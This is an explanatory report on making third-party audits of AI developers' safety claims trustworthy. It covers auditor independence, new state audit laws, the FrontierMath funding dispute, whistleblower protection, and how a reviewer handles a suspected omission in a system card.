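Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust. The engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, whereas honest measurement errors would have fallen on both sides of it.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

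The plants' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the air and water pollutants measured (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings varied). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from accurate reports because the regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment does not show whether plants and auditors had agreed to falsify anything. Many auditors may simply have known what their clients wanted. The new rules worked without proof of a secret agreement, which makes them attractive in a field where such proof would be very hard to get. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment across the state.

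### How far the experiment carries over to AI

The rechecks are the measure that AI reviewers could copy most directly. A second team with the same model and settings can rerun a test, much as the engineers remeasured a chimney. A judgement in a risk report would be harder to recheck, because two honest experts can disagree about how much danger remains.

The small number of AI developers and evaluators is a bigger problem, because random rechecks can easily miss an evaluator that files few reports. If engineers recheck a fifth of all reports at random, an auditor who files 20 false reports has a 99% chance of having at least one rechecked. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that files a single false report in a year has a 20% chance of having it rechecked. A second team would have to recheck every one of the few reviews that decide whether a dangerous model can launch.

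Random assignment is also weaker in a small field. If only four evaluators can do a job, a developer can try to stay on good terms with all of them, and a review that needs a specialist in biology or cybersecurity might have only one or two candidates. Paying evaluators a fixed fee from a common fund would be easier to copy than random assignment. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money for this purpose, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would fund and accredit evaluators, so that safety claims no longer depend on companies' own tests or on vendors they select.

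Paying evaluators from a common fund may achieve less on its own than the Gujarat reform did, because the researchers changed several things at once and cannot say how much each contributed. An evaluator paid from the fund still has a reason to please the developer if it needs the developer's permission to enter the building.

Rechecks also work only if nobody knows in advance which reports the second team will choose. KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits the US audit regulator planned to inspect. Former employees of the regulator had brought some of that information to the firm. If Larkfield's evaluator knew that nobody would recheck its biology report, it could be lax on that report and careful on the others.

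The plants in Gujarat could not opt out of audits, and they cut pollution because a regulator might act on the reports. Truthful AI audits will do little to reduce danger if developers can ignore them or choose not to commission them.

### Who may audit

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors, but developers still choose their own auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary status for auditors, the independent verification organisation (IVO). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO can take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the results. The IVO must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The state must set up procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest or material misrepresentations in its reports.

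The ban on result-based fees prevents a bargain in which the auditor earns a bonus if Heron 3 passes, but an auditor may still hope that a favourable report will lead to more work. An IVO must tell the state each year about any funding changes that bear on its independence, which would help readers notice if one customer came to provide most of its income.

AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit assesses internal controls or systems needed to comply with state law, so a purely scientific study of a model's abilities may not count. According to a law firm's account of both laws on Mondaq, registered auditors cannot evaluate their own earlier work. A firm that had helped Larkfield design its biology tests, for example, could not later audit them. Auditors also cannot assign anyone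 who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months.

According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors also cannot seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards. Under the final rule, an auditor could write a generous report on Larkfield and start negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

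Neither law requires developers to commission an audit. Lawmakers also removed a proposed state commission and minimum safety standards from SB 813 in August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those changes but still considers a California framework for IVOs premature. Developers have some incentive to take part, because an audit under the new standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by a model.

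California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, brings forward the state's deadline for publishing its criteria for IVOs from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and its deadline for setting up the register from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. Newsom's request for expert advice also covered whether IVOs should verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

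The advice, published in November, goes much further than the laws. According to CalMatters, the experts recommend that the state license IVOs and consider assigning them to developers. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that IVOs would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings. None of this is binding unless lawmakers approve it. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that in late November Newsom asked lawmakers to pass drafted bills before he leaves office.

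The table compares the reforms in Gujarat with California's current laws and the November advice.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | California, current laws | California, November advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the auditor** | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer | Possibly the state |
| **Who pays** | The plant | A central fund | Usually the developer, with no link to results | Developers |
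| **Who checks the auditor** | The regulator, with no routine rechecks | Independent engineers, at random | The state, which can investigate alleged violations | The state, which would receive unredacted findings |
| **Is the audit compulsory?** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The act requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording, notes that the law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. Compulsory audits prevent developers from avoiding scrutiny altogether, but a developer that can choose its auditor can still look for a lenient one.

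Reputation encourages auditors to be honest only if the people choosing them want an honest report. The Transparency Coalition expects reputation to help keep auditors honest, and points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. Fear of a similar fate probably deters some auditors, but in Gujarat, plants chose their own auditors, and a reputation for strictness would have been bad for an auditor's business.

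Some proposals would give auditors an overseer independent of the developers. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry-led audits and standards lack credibility. It proposes a permanent board that would keep audit standards up to date, as boards do in accounting, and examine how developers build models as well as the finished product.

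Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes a new state research centre where more than 80 scientists will contribute to testing advanced systems. Developers do not hire these researchers and cannot offer them another contract. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so its researchers see much less than hired auditors would.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

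Hidden funding can make a source look more independent than it is, as a dispute over a mathematics test shows. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that models could not find online. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had scored above 2%. Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

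In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch planned to hold back a set of problems to check OpenAI's claims independently.

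An OpenAI researcher replied publicly that the company had not trained on FrontierMath or used it to guide o3's development. He said staff had downloaded the problems for testing long after the training data was final, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

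The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not show that the earlier score was false, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model and probably more computing power, and Epoch's set of problems had changed. An OpenAI employee explained that the company had tuned the public version for speed and everyday use.

Nothing public shows that Epoch and OpenAI colluded to inflate the score, but they did keep a relevant fact from readers and from some of the people who wrote the test. Their contract required this silence, so it was deliberate, although companies often have ordinary commercial reasons for confidentiality.

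Manheim and colleagues argue that a developer with access to the questions can invalidate a test without training on them, by selecting whatever happens to score well. OpenAI's account of when it looked at the results answers that objection directly, but it is still the company's own statement. A reviewer could check it against download logs and the date on which staff chose the version.

Before relying on an outside test, a reviewer should ask who paid for it, who owns the questions, who has seen the answers, and whether a contract bars the evaluator from disclosing any of this. California's new laws might not have helped with FrontierMath, because an institute that only writes a test may not count as an auditor.

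### How often insiders reveal fraud

If every document and reviewer supports a false claim, the person most likely to expose it is someone who saw how it came about. In the ACFE's 2024 report, tips uncovered 43% of frauds and external audits only 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees.

These figures overstate how much a reviewer of safety documentation can expect from tips. The ACFE relies on cases that its members chose to report, and most involve theft or corruption rather than false company reports. External auditors also do not usually look for employees stealing cash.

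A closer comparison is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), which covers alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It credits employees with revealing 17% of the cases, auditors with 10% and the SEC with 7%. Journalists and industry regulators were also important. Employees were the largest of these groups, but most frauds came to light in other ways.

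Both studies include only detected frauds, so they can show who tends to find out first, but not how often employees stay silent about frauds that are never detected.

Employees have strong reasons to stay silent. Of the whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. In industries where the government was a major customer, whistleblowers could claim a share of the money it recovered. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in those industries, compared with 14% elsewhere. The industries differ in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

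A conspiracy becomes riskier as more people join it. If each participant has a 10% chance of telling somebody, independently of the others, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three will talk and a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. The real chance could be much lower, because people who want to hide something choose colleagues they trust and may work in a small team in which everyone owns shares. A lack of tips is therefore weak evidence that a developer is honest.

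### Protection for people who report

California's SB 53 protects AI employees from retaliation if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Because the law also bans false statements about catastrophic risks, an employee may be able to report a false system card without first proving that the model is dangerous.

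Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to action against them, such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

SB 53 has serious gaps. It would probably cover Larkfield's head of biological testing but might not cover the product manager who saw the threshold change, though a more general California law protects other employees who report suspected violations. SB 53 does not cover contractors, and the November advice in California recommends adding them and former employees. SB 53 also leaves outside evaluators off its list of people to whom staff can report. A reviewer should therefore not promise an employee that the law protects their conversation, and should suggest that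 the employee talk to a lawyer before handing over documents.

AB 1405 prohibits registered auditors from preventing or punishing specified kinds of whistleblowing by their employees, who are best placed to notice collusion with a developer. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft federal law, also includes a section against retaliation.

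The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who sent the report. This makes the channel more useful than an anonymous letter, because a vague first message can lead to checkable details.

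Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects current and former staff, contractors and job applicants, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. However, the protection depends on EU countries' national laws, and many employees of the leading developers work in the United States.

A contract can discourage reports even if it doesn't ban them. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel departing employees' vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. The company then released former employees from these terms. A reviewer can ask a developer for its standard exit agreement before deciding how much weight to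 give former employees' silence.

### Testing a tip

Most people who report a concern probably mean well, but they can misread what they saw, and a few may want to hurt a manager or a competitor. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5% of safety documents contain fraud. Suppose reviewers also receive tips for 30% of the fraudulent documents and 3% of the honest ones. Out of 2,000 documents, 30 fraudulent ones and 57 honest ones would draw tips, so about a third of the tips would be right. These rates are invented, but they show why a tip can strongly justify an investigation without being enough to justify an accusation.

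Suppose Larkfield's reviewer receives an anonymous message claiming that the company ran the virus-planning test on Heron 3, that the model scored 96% and that managers left the result out of the system card. The reviewer should first ask what the writer saw personally, since "I opened the results file" is much more useful than "everyone on the team knows". The reviewer should then ask for something that records can confirm, such as a date, file name or job number.

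Asking Larkfield for that exact file would show managers that somebody had talked and might identify the person. Requesting every biology job from the same month, along with records from another team, is safer and also makes it harder for Larkfield to guess which file to alter. If the reviewer has already been sampling records at random, one more request will attract little attention.

Even if the file exists, it may have an innocent explanation. An engineer might have copied Heron 2's old answers into a folder labelled "Heron 3" to check the grading software, or a fault in that software might have produced the 96%. A junior employee who saw only the folder could mistake either for a hidden result and report it in good faith. The reviewer should open the job record to see which checkpoint ran, then regrade some of the answers.

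A malicious tipster can mix true details with a false accusation. Anyone with access to the computing cluster could supply a real job number, so the number shows that the tipster is probably an insider, but not that managers hid anything. Screenshots are easy to fake, so the reviewer should look for the original file. If the tip includes an email from a manager ordering an omission, the reviewer should look for that email on the mail server and in other recipients' accounts.

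A tip can be true even if the person who sent it holds a grudge. Someone who lost a promotion may be more willing to report a real fraud, and may have lost the promotion for objecting to it. The reviewer should note the motive and then ask whether the evidence would be convincing if it had come from someone else. Three tips should count as one source if all the writers heard the story from the same colleague.

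If the job does not appear in the records, the tip may be wrong or somebody may have deleted its record. The reviewer can look for traces of the job elsewhere, such as a gap in the job numbers, unexplained computing hours or an invoice from the experts who graded the answers. If the reviewer finds none and the writer of the tip stops replying, the reviewer should record the allegation as unconfirmed rather than false.

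If the records show a Heron 3 run with a score of 96%, the reviewer no longer has to rely on the anonymous writer. They can show Larkfield the job record and ask why the result is missing from the card, without mentioning the tip.

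## What reviewers do once they suspect fraud

Larkfield's reviewer now has a job record showing that Heron 3 scored 96% on a virus-planning test that the system card never mentions. The record does not show who left the result out, or why. A careless next step could prompt somebody to delete the evidence or lead the reviewer to accuse an honest company. Financial auditors and US drug regulators each have their own written procedure for this stage. AI reviewers don't seem to have a shared one, so they have to borrow from those fields.

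### The auditor's procedure

ISA 240 (Revised) sets out the auditor's duties in paragraphs 54 to 68. It binds only auditors of financial statements, and for most companies it will first apply to the audit of their 2027 accounts.

In one of the IAASB's examples, someone alleges through a company's fraud hotline that managers inflated profits through deals with related parties, meaning people or firms connected to the company, and that the deals had no business purpose. The auditor must first try to understand what happened by questioning managers, ordinarily at least one level above the people who seem to be involved, and the board if appropriate. The auditor may also read the hotline files, talk to the company's lawyers and bring in a forensic specialist.

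If the company has investigated the matter itself, the auditor has to judge whether it did so properly. The IAASB suggests looking at how competent and objective the investigators were, and whether the company fixed the cause of the problem as well as the false figure.

The auditor can stop there if the matter is "clearly inconsequential", such as an employee stealing office supplies, though managers should still be told. Otherwise, the partner in charge must decide whether to add tests and whether to re-examine earlier years' audits. In one example, the partner doubts the managers' integrity so much that all audit work stops until the matter is resolved.

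Once auditors find a misstatement due to fraud, they must also reconsider the evidence they already have, including managers' written statements. The IAASB warns that a fraud is unlikely to be an isolated occurrence. If a finance director forged one small invoice, auditors can no longer take at face value a letter the same director signed about something much larger. Before finishing, auditors must check whether their original view of the fraud risks still holds and whether the evidence is sufficient.

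Auditors must promptly tell the appropriate managers about a suspected fraud. They must also tell the board if the suspected fraud involves managers or employees with important control duties, or if it involves anyone else and is not clearly inconsequential. When managers are the suspects, the auditor and the board discuss what further work the audit needs. An auditor who also doubts the board's honesty may need legal advice. Some laws, including some money-laundering laws, forbid auditors from alerting the company because a warning could spoil an official investigation.

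The standard does not itself require auditors to report fraud to the authorities, but they have to find out whether a law or their profession's ethics rules require or permit it. If reporting is optional, the IAASB suggests that they consider the public interest and any views regulators have expressed. They can also consult a regulator in confidence before deciding, unless that would break the law or their duty of confidentiality.

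The auditor's public report may also have to change. If the accounts are materially misstated because of fraud, or the auditor cannot get enough evidence to tell, the auditor considers whether to accept the accounts apart from a stated problem (a qualified opinion), reject them as a whole (an adverse opinion), or give no opinion (a disclaimer). For listed companies, the report must also describe the fraud-related matters that were most significant in the audit, under a subheading that makes clear that they relate to fraud.

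An auditor withdraws only in exceptional cases, such as when a company refuses to act on a fraud. The auditor checks whether the law allows withdrawal, explains the reasons to managers and the board, and finds out whether anyone else must be told. If the law forbids withdrawal, the auditor considers a disclaimer instead. Throughout, the auditor records the suspicion, the tests, the judgements, and the company's response. The auditor must also record how they dealt with any evidence that contradicts the final conclusion.

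### What the revision changed

Many of these duties existed before. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) explains that the board gathered them into a separate section and turned some earlier guidance into requirements. The board added the "clearly inconsequential" threshold after commenters on the draft objected to running the full procedure on meritless allegations. Auditors must understand an allegation before they can dismiss it.

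Auditors must now tell the board about more cases. Under the old standard, they had to report fraud by ordinary employees only if it materially misstated the accounts. The new standard also adds the final step back, the fraud subheading and a duty to understand the company's whistleblower programme.

The IAASB rejected two ideas that are just as relevant to AI. It decided not to require a "suspicious mindset", because that could blur the line between an ordinary audit and a forensic one, in which investigators set out to find wrongdoing. It also dropped a plan to make auditors state when they had no significant fraud matters to report, partly because readers might have taken the statement as stronger assurance than an audit can give. Readers might make the same mistake when an AI evaluator writes "we found no evidence of concealment" after a three-week review.

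The standard could still apply indirectly to a false safety claim. The IAASB's fraud risk factors include materially misleading statements in an annual report about a company's products or technology. If Larkfield repeated its biology claim in its annual report, its financial auditor would have a reason to worry about the managers' honesty. But the auditor would then look for errors in the accounts and would not assess whether Heron 3 was dangerous.

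### The Application Integrity Policy

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug, so it can act on unreliable data before it knows who is to blame. The FDA adopted its Application Integrity Policy in response to a scandal over generic drugs. According to the agency's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), investigators found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal gratuities from drug companies and that eleven companies had submitted false data.

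The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy*, a set of instructions for staff, generally applies when a pattern or practice of wrongful acts raises a significant question about the reliability of a company's data. It counts repeated errors caused by negligence or incompetence as wrongful acts. A false statement or omission has to be material, and officials should record their decision about materiality in writing. If the doubts concern only one application, officials normally deal with them through ordinary review, unless the cause, such as untrained staff or missing procedures, could affect other applications too.

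While officials are investigating, the scientists reviewing an application do not tell the company what they suspect or ask it to correct the suspicious data unless the compliance office directs them to. If the agency then invokes the policy, it writes to the company and stops scientific review of every affected application until it has checked whether the data are reliable. The company has ten days to say what it will do with each application.

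The FDA makes exceptions for the public's benefit. It can go on reviewing a medically necessary product, or one with a single supplier, and it still accepts reports of harmful side effects. Someone reviewing an AI developer's safety documentation could similarly refuse to rely on the developer's safety claims but still read its incident reports, because a developer that has lost the reviewer's trust may still have an urgent danger to report.

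If an application contains fraudulent data that make it unreliable, the FDA ordinarily refuses or withdraws approval, even if the company offers to replace the false parts. The company has to start again with a new application that identifies what was false, and its most senior executive should certify that the new version is true. To restore trust more generally, a company ordinarily has to take four steps:

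- It cooperates fully with federal investigators, who look for the cause and extent of the wrongdoing.
- It identifies everyone who was or may have been involved and removes them from any real authority over matters that the FDA regulates.
- It runs an internal review with qualified outside consultants. Any report the consultants give the company should go to the FDA at the same time.
- It commits in writing to a plan for preventing a repeat, signed by its most senior executive.

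Inspectors then return to look for positive evidence that the company's data are now reliable. The third step would be the most useful to copy in AI, because a company cannot soften a report that the regulator received on the same day as the company.

A company can take years to get off the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List*. The agency has removed four of the companies it added after the start of 2004, after they had spent between about 18 months and ten years on the list. Eleven companies remain, five of them apparently out of business. The eleven include the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, which the FDA listed in 2009 over its plant at Paonta Sahib. The agency's page shows no additions since 2011. It doesn't show why, but companies may now behave better, or officials may prefer other powers.

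The policy works because a drug company cannot sell a new drug without approval. Larkfield, however, can keep selling Heron 3 even if an AI evaluator stops reading its documents. A large customer, such as a government department, has more influence. It could, for example, refuse to buy any Larkfield model until an outside reviewer had checked the company's other system cards. The department would have to prove only that it could no longer rely on the data, not that anyone had lied.

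### The first days at Larkfield

Like an auditor, an AI evaluator usually works inside the company by invitation and cannot send in inspectors. The steps below are a proposal for adapting both procedures to Larkfield, and no evaluator has tested them as a set.

The reviewer first saves the job record and notes when and how they found it. They then calculate the record's cryptographic hash and send it to their lawyer. If Larkfield later claims that the reviewer altered the record, the hash can be used to check whether it has changed since then.

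Larkfield also needs to preserve evidence that financial auditors never have to consider: the exact checkpoint that scored 96%, the questions and Heron 3's answers, the version of the grading software, and the hidden instructions and filters in the public product. Developers delete old checkpoints to save storage, and once this one is gone nobody can repeat the test. If the reviewer asked for a general hold on the first day, they can extend it to every model and team so that the request doesn't single out the biology result.

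The reviewer next gets legal advice, before discussing the 96% with Larkfield. The reviewer needs to know what the contract allows them to say and to whom, whether any law obliges them to report, and how to protect the person who sent the tip. Larkfield's lawyers cannot give this advice because they represent Larkfield.

The reviewer then widens the sample. Suppose the system card contains 40 results, and the people who could have removed the virus-planning score controlled 12 of them. The reviewer rechecks all 12, plus 10 chosen at random from the other 28. If three of those 28 are false, the random 10 have about a 75% chance of including at least one. To look for other omissions, the reviewer checks the full list of test jobs against the system cards, including the card for Heron 2.

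A second team should look at the evidence before the first team becomes attached to its theory. The reviewer could give the second team Heron 3's answers mixed with those of two other models and ask it to grade them all, without telling it which score matters. If the second team also scores Heron 3 at about 96%, a grading error is unlikely. Another team member could argue Larkfield's side and list every innocent explanation that the records do not yet exclude.

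### Hearing the company's explanation

Larkfield should have a chance to explain the result before anyone outside reads about it. Choosing whom to ask is difficult because the product manager may be involved. The reviewer would normally go to that person's superior, but at a small company the superior may be the chief executive who approved the launch, and then the reviewer should go to the board. This is much easier if the contract already names a board member for the purpose. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asked for direct contact with the board, which would give embedded evaluators such a route.

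The reviewer shows that person the job record, asks for an explanation with supporting documents, and sets a deadline of perhaps five working days. Larkfield might reply that an engineer had pasted the answer key into the prompt to test the grading software. The reviewer can check this against the saved prompt. If the explanation is true, the reviewer records it and closes the matter. If the prompt contains no answers, the explanation is false, and the reviewer should find out whether the person who gave it knew that.

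The reviewer may need to warn of a possible danger to the public before that deadline. If the 96% is real, customers may already have a model that could help someone plan dangerous experiments. The reviewer can tell Larkfield's security team the same day that a job record suggests a higher biological risk than the card does, and ask it to check the safeguards, without mentioning the suspicion of fraud. This may still alert a guilty manager, which is a good reason to save the evidence first. Financial auditors seldom face this choice, because false accounts rarely put anyone in physical danger within a week.

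### Deciding whether published results still stand

If the reviewer had already published a favourable report on Heron 3, some of the report's findings would depend more on Larkfield's honesty than others, so one missing test would not make them all worthless.

| Finding in the earlier report | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's own private test, on a model confirmed to be the released version | Keep it, unless somebody at Larkfield had seen the questions |
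| The reviewer's own test, on a model that Larkfield said was the released version | Suspend it until another source confirms which model it was |
| Reruns of tests that Larkfield selected | Keep the scores, but withdraw any suggestion that the tests were complete |
| A claim supported only by a written representation | Withdraw it unless other evidence supports it |
| A date taken from a log that the suspects could edit | Suspend it and compare the log with a backup or an outside copy |

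The reviewer should attach a dated notice to the report that lists the findings readers should no longer rely on. Scientific journals do something similar when they publish an "expression of concern" about a paper while an investigation continues. The notice need not mention fraud. It could read: "We have found a test result that we did not have when we wrote this report. Until we have examined it, please do not rely on our conclusion about biological risk."

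### Confidentiality, libel and lost access

Reporting suspected fraud may break the reviewer's contract. The IAASB notes that the accounting profession's international ethics code lets accountants disclose confidential information when they have a legal or professional duty or right to do so. AI evaluators have no equivalent code, so whether they can disclose such information depends mostly on their contracts and any legal protection.

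Some of that protection exists. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields individuals from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not cover publication, and a company might still sue for breach of contract. California also bars employers from stopping employees from reporting suspected violations to public bodies, according to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53. This could help the evaluator's staff if their boss wanted to keep quiet. It is less clear that it helps the evaluator itself, which is not Larkfield's employee.

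The known agreements between evaluators and developers differ in what they would let an evaluator publish in a case like Larkfield's. METR could publish such a finding about Anthropic without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. For METR's earlier review of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published, so OpenAI could have blocked the finding. If an OpenAI employee told Apollo Research about a missing test, Apollo could publish the information only if OpenAI attested to it or Apollo established it independently, for which a job record might be enough. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could still report the refusal.

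A right to redact is reasonable when it protects a password or a recipe for a pathogen, but much harder to defend when the people accused of hiding a result decide what counts as sensitive. It would be fairer to have someone outside both organisations decide on disputed redactions, and to require the report to include how many there were and the reasons for them.

Even a reviewer who is free to publish can face a defamation claim. In the United States, a company that counts as a public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it was true. English law is harder on publishers, who generally have to prove that a damaging statement is true or rely on another defence, such as a reasonable belief that publishing it was in the public interest. A company suing in England must show serious financial loss, which a developer might be able to do if it had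 just lost a large contract. Legal costs could also ruin a small nonprofit even if it won the case.

Careful wording reduces legal risk and is more accurate. Whether Larkfield committed fraud is for a court to decide, but a reviewer can support each of these statements with records: "Larkfield ran this test on 9 May, the model scored 96%, and the system card does not mention it. Larkfield told us that the omission was an oversight." Truth is a defence to defamation but not to breach of contract, so an accurate sentence can still violate a confidentiality agreement.

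A reviewer who withdraws may also lose access to the evidence. When an auditor of a large company resigns, investors notice, and the company usually has to find another. A developer with no legal duty to commission a review can go without one. Withdrawal may suit a dishonest developer very well, because it removes the only outsider who knows where to look. If the evidence is still accessible, it is usually better to stay, finish collecting it, and state the unresolved suspicion in the report. Withdrawal makes more sense once Larkfield blocks the work or tries to use the reviewer's name to reassure customers. The reviewer should then announce that the review ended early, even if the contract does not allow them to say why.

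### Reporting duties under the new AI laws

Mondaq's account of California's new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, mentions no duty for auditors to report a developer's suspected fraud to the state. AB 1405 does require each covered audit report to include the results with supporting documents, any measures to correct problems, and a signed statement of compliance. The report must also state whether the company followed its own safety standards and describe the limits of the audit. Auditors must keep the reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

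These rules would make a suspicion harder to conceal. An auditor who could not explain the 96% result would have to mention it somewhere, at least as a limit on the audit. If investigators reopened the case eight years later, the documents should still exist. But a report can stay in the developer's files without any official reading it. Under SB 813, independent verification organisations send the state an annual report, but the required contents that Mondaq lists cover the organisation's own methods, governance and funding, not its suspicions about particular clients.

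According to Plural Policy's summary, an earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. Auditors should check whether the final law has such a rule and read any exceptions with a lawyer, because these could determine whether they may go to the authorities. CalMatters reports that the law will also let members of the public report misconduct by registered auditors through the state's registry. An evaluator's employee could use the registry to report a superior who had suppressed a finding, but a developer's staff could also use it to harass an auditor for being thorough.

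If California adopts the November advice to give regulators unredacted findings, developers will have less control over who learns of a suspected fraud. In Illinois, the publication rules in SB 315 should let an auditor describe an unexplained omission in a public report. Before accepting the work, the auditor should get advice on whether the law also requires or permits reporting directly to the state.

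Some large gaps remain. Because embedded evaluations have no standards yet, there is no agreed rule on when an evaluator should tell the board, when to correct a published report, or when to warn another evaluator who is testing the same model. Until there is one, reviewers have to settle these points in the contract. Larkfield's reviewer would want at least five terms in writing:

- The contract names a board member whom the reviewer can contact without going through managers.
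- The reviewer may disclose suspected violations of law to a public authority and to their own lawyer.
- Larkfield preserves the relevant checkpoints and logs until an agreed date after publication, and longer if the reviewer raises a concern.
- The reviewer may correct or withdraw a published finding without Larkfield's consent.
- The reviewer may announce that the review ended early, whichever side ended it.

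An honest developer gives up little by agreeing to these terms. It may still fairly object to details, such as the cost of storing large checkpoints for years, and the two sides can negotiate these. If Larkfield refuses the second term altogether, the reviewer should ask for the reason in writing and reconsider taking the job.

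## Legal penalties and official investigations

If Larkfield's reviewer reports the missing 96% score to the authorities, officials could act under several laws. These laws differ most in what officials must prove about the people responsible for the system card. Some cover careless mistakes, while others require proof that somebody lied or ignored an obvious risk of being wrong.

### What each law forbids

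California's SB 53 bans two kinds of materially false or misleading statements. Frontier developers may not make such statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, also may not make them about following their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

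SB 53's exception applies only if a developer acted both in good faith and reasonably. Someone who sincerely believes a false test result but never checked it may have acted in good faith but unreasonably, so SB 53 can cover carelessness that the rule in *Derry v Peek* excuses. If the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute went to court, OpenAI's reading of its framework would have to be reasonable as well as sincere for the exception to apply.

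The first ban covers only claims about catastrophic risk, which under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The ban could apply to a false claim that Heron 3 can't help make a biological weapon, but not to a false claim that it is suitable for teenagers.

California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. If Larkfield earned $2 billion a year, the maximum penalty for one violation would equal about four and a half hours' revenue. A delayed launch could easily cost more, so the penalty alone would not deter a developer that was willing to lie.

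New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), lawyers at the firm Cooley, explain in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that developers will have to send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law bans materially false or misleading statements in these reports. Pao and colleagues do not mention any need to prove that the developer knew a report was false, but developers should check the final text for an exception like California's.

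The EU AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models who intentionally or negligently supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

General US consumer-protection law covers false safety claims about almost any product, including AI. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, whether or not the company meant to mislead. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged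 that independent tests had found it only 53% accurate on general text. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

States have their own versions of this law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's version bans "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. A practice is "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, so a court could rule against a company without finding that it intended to deceive.

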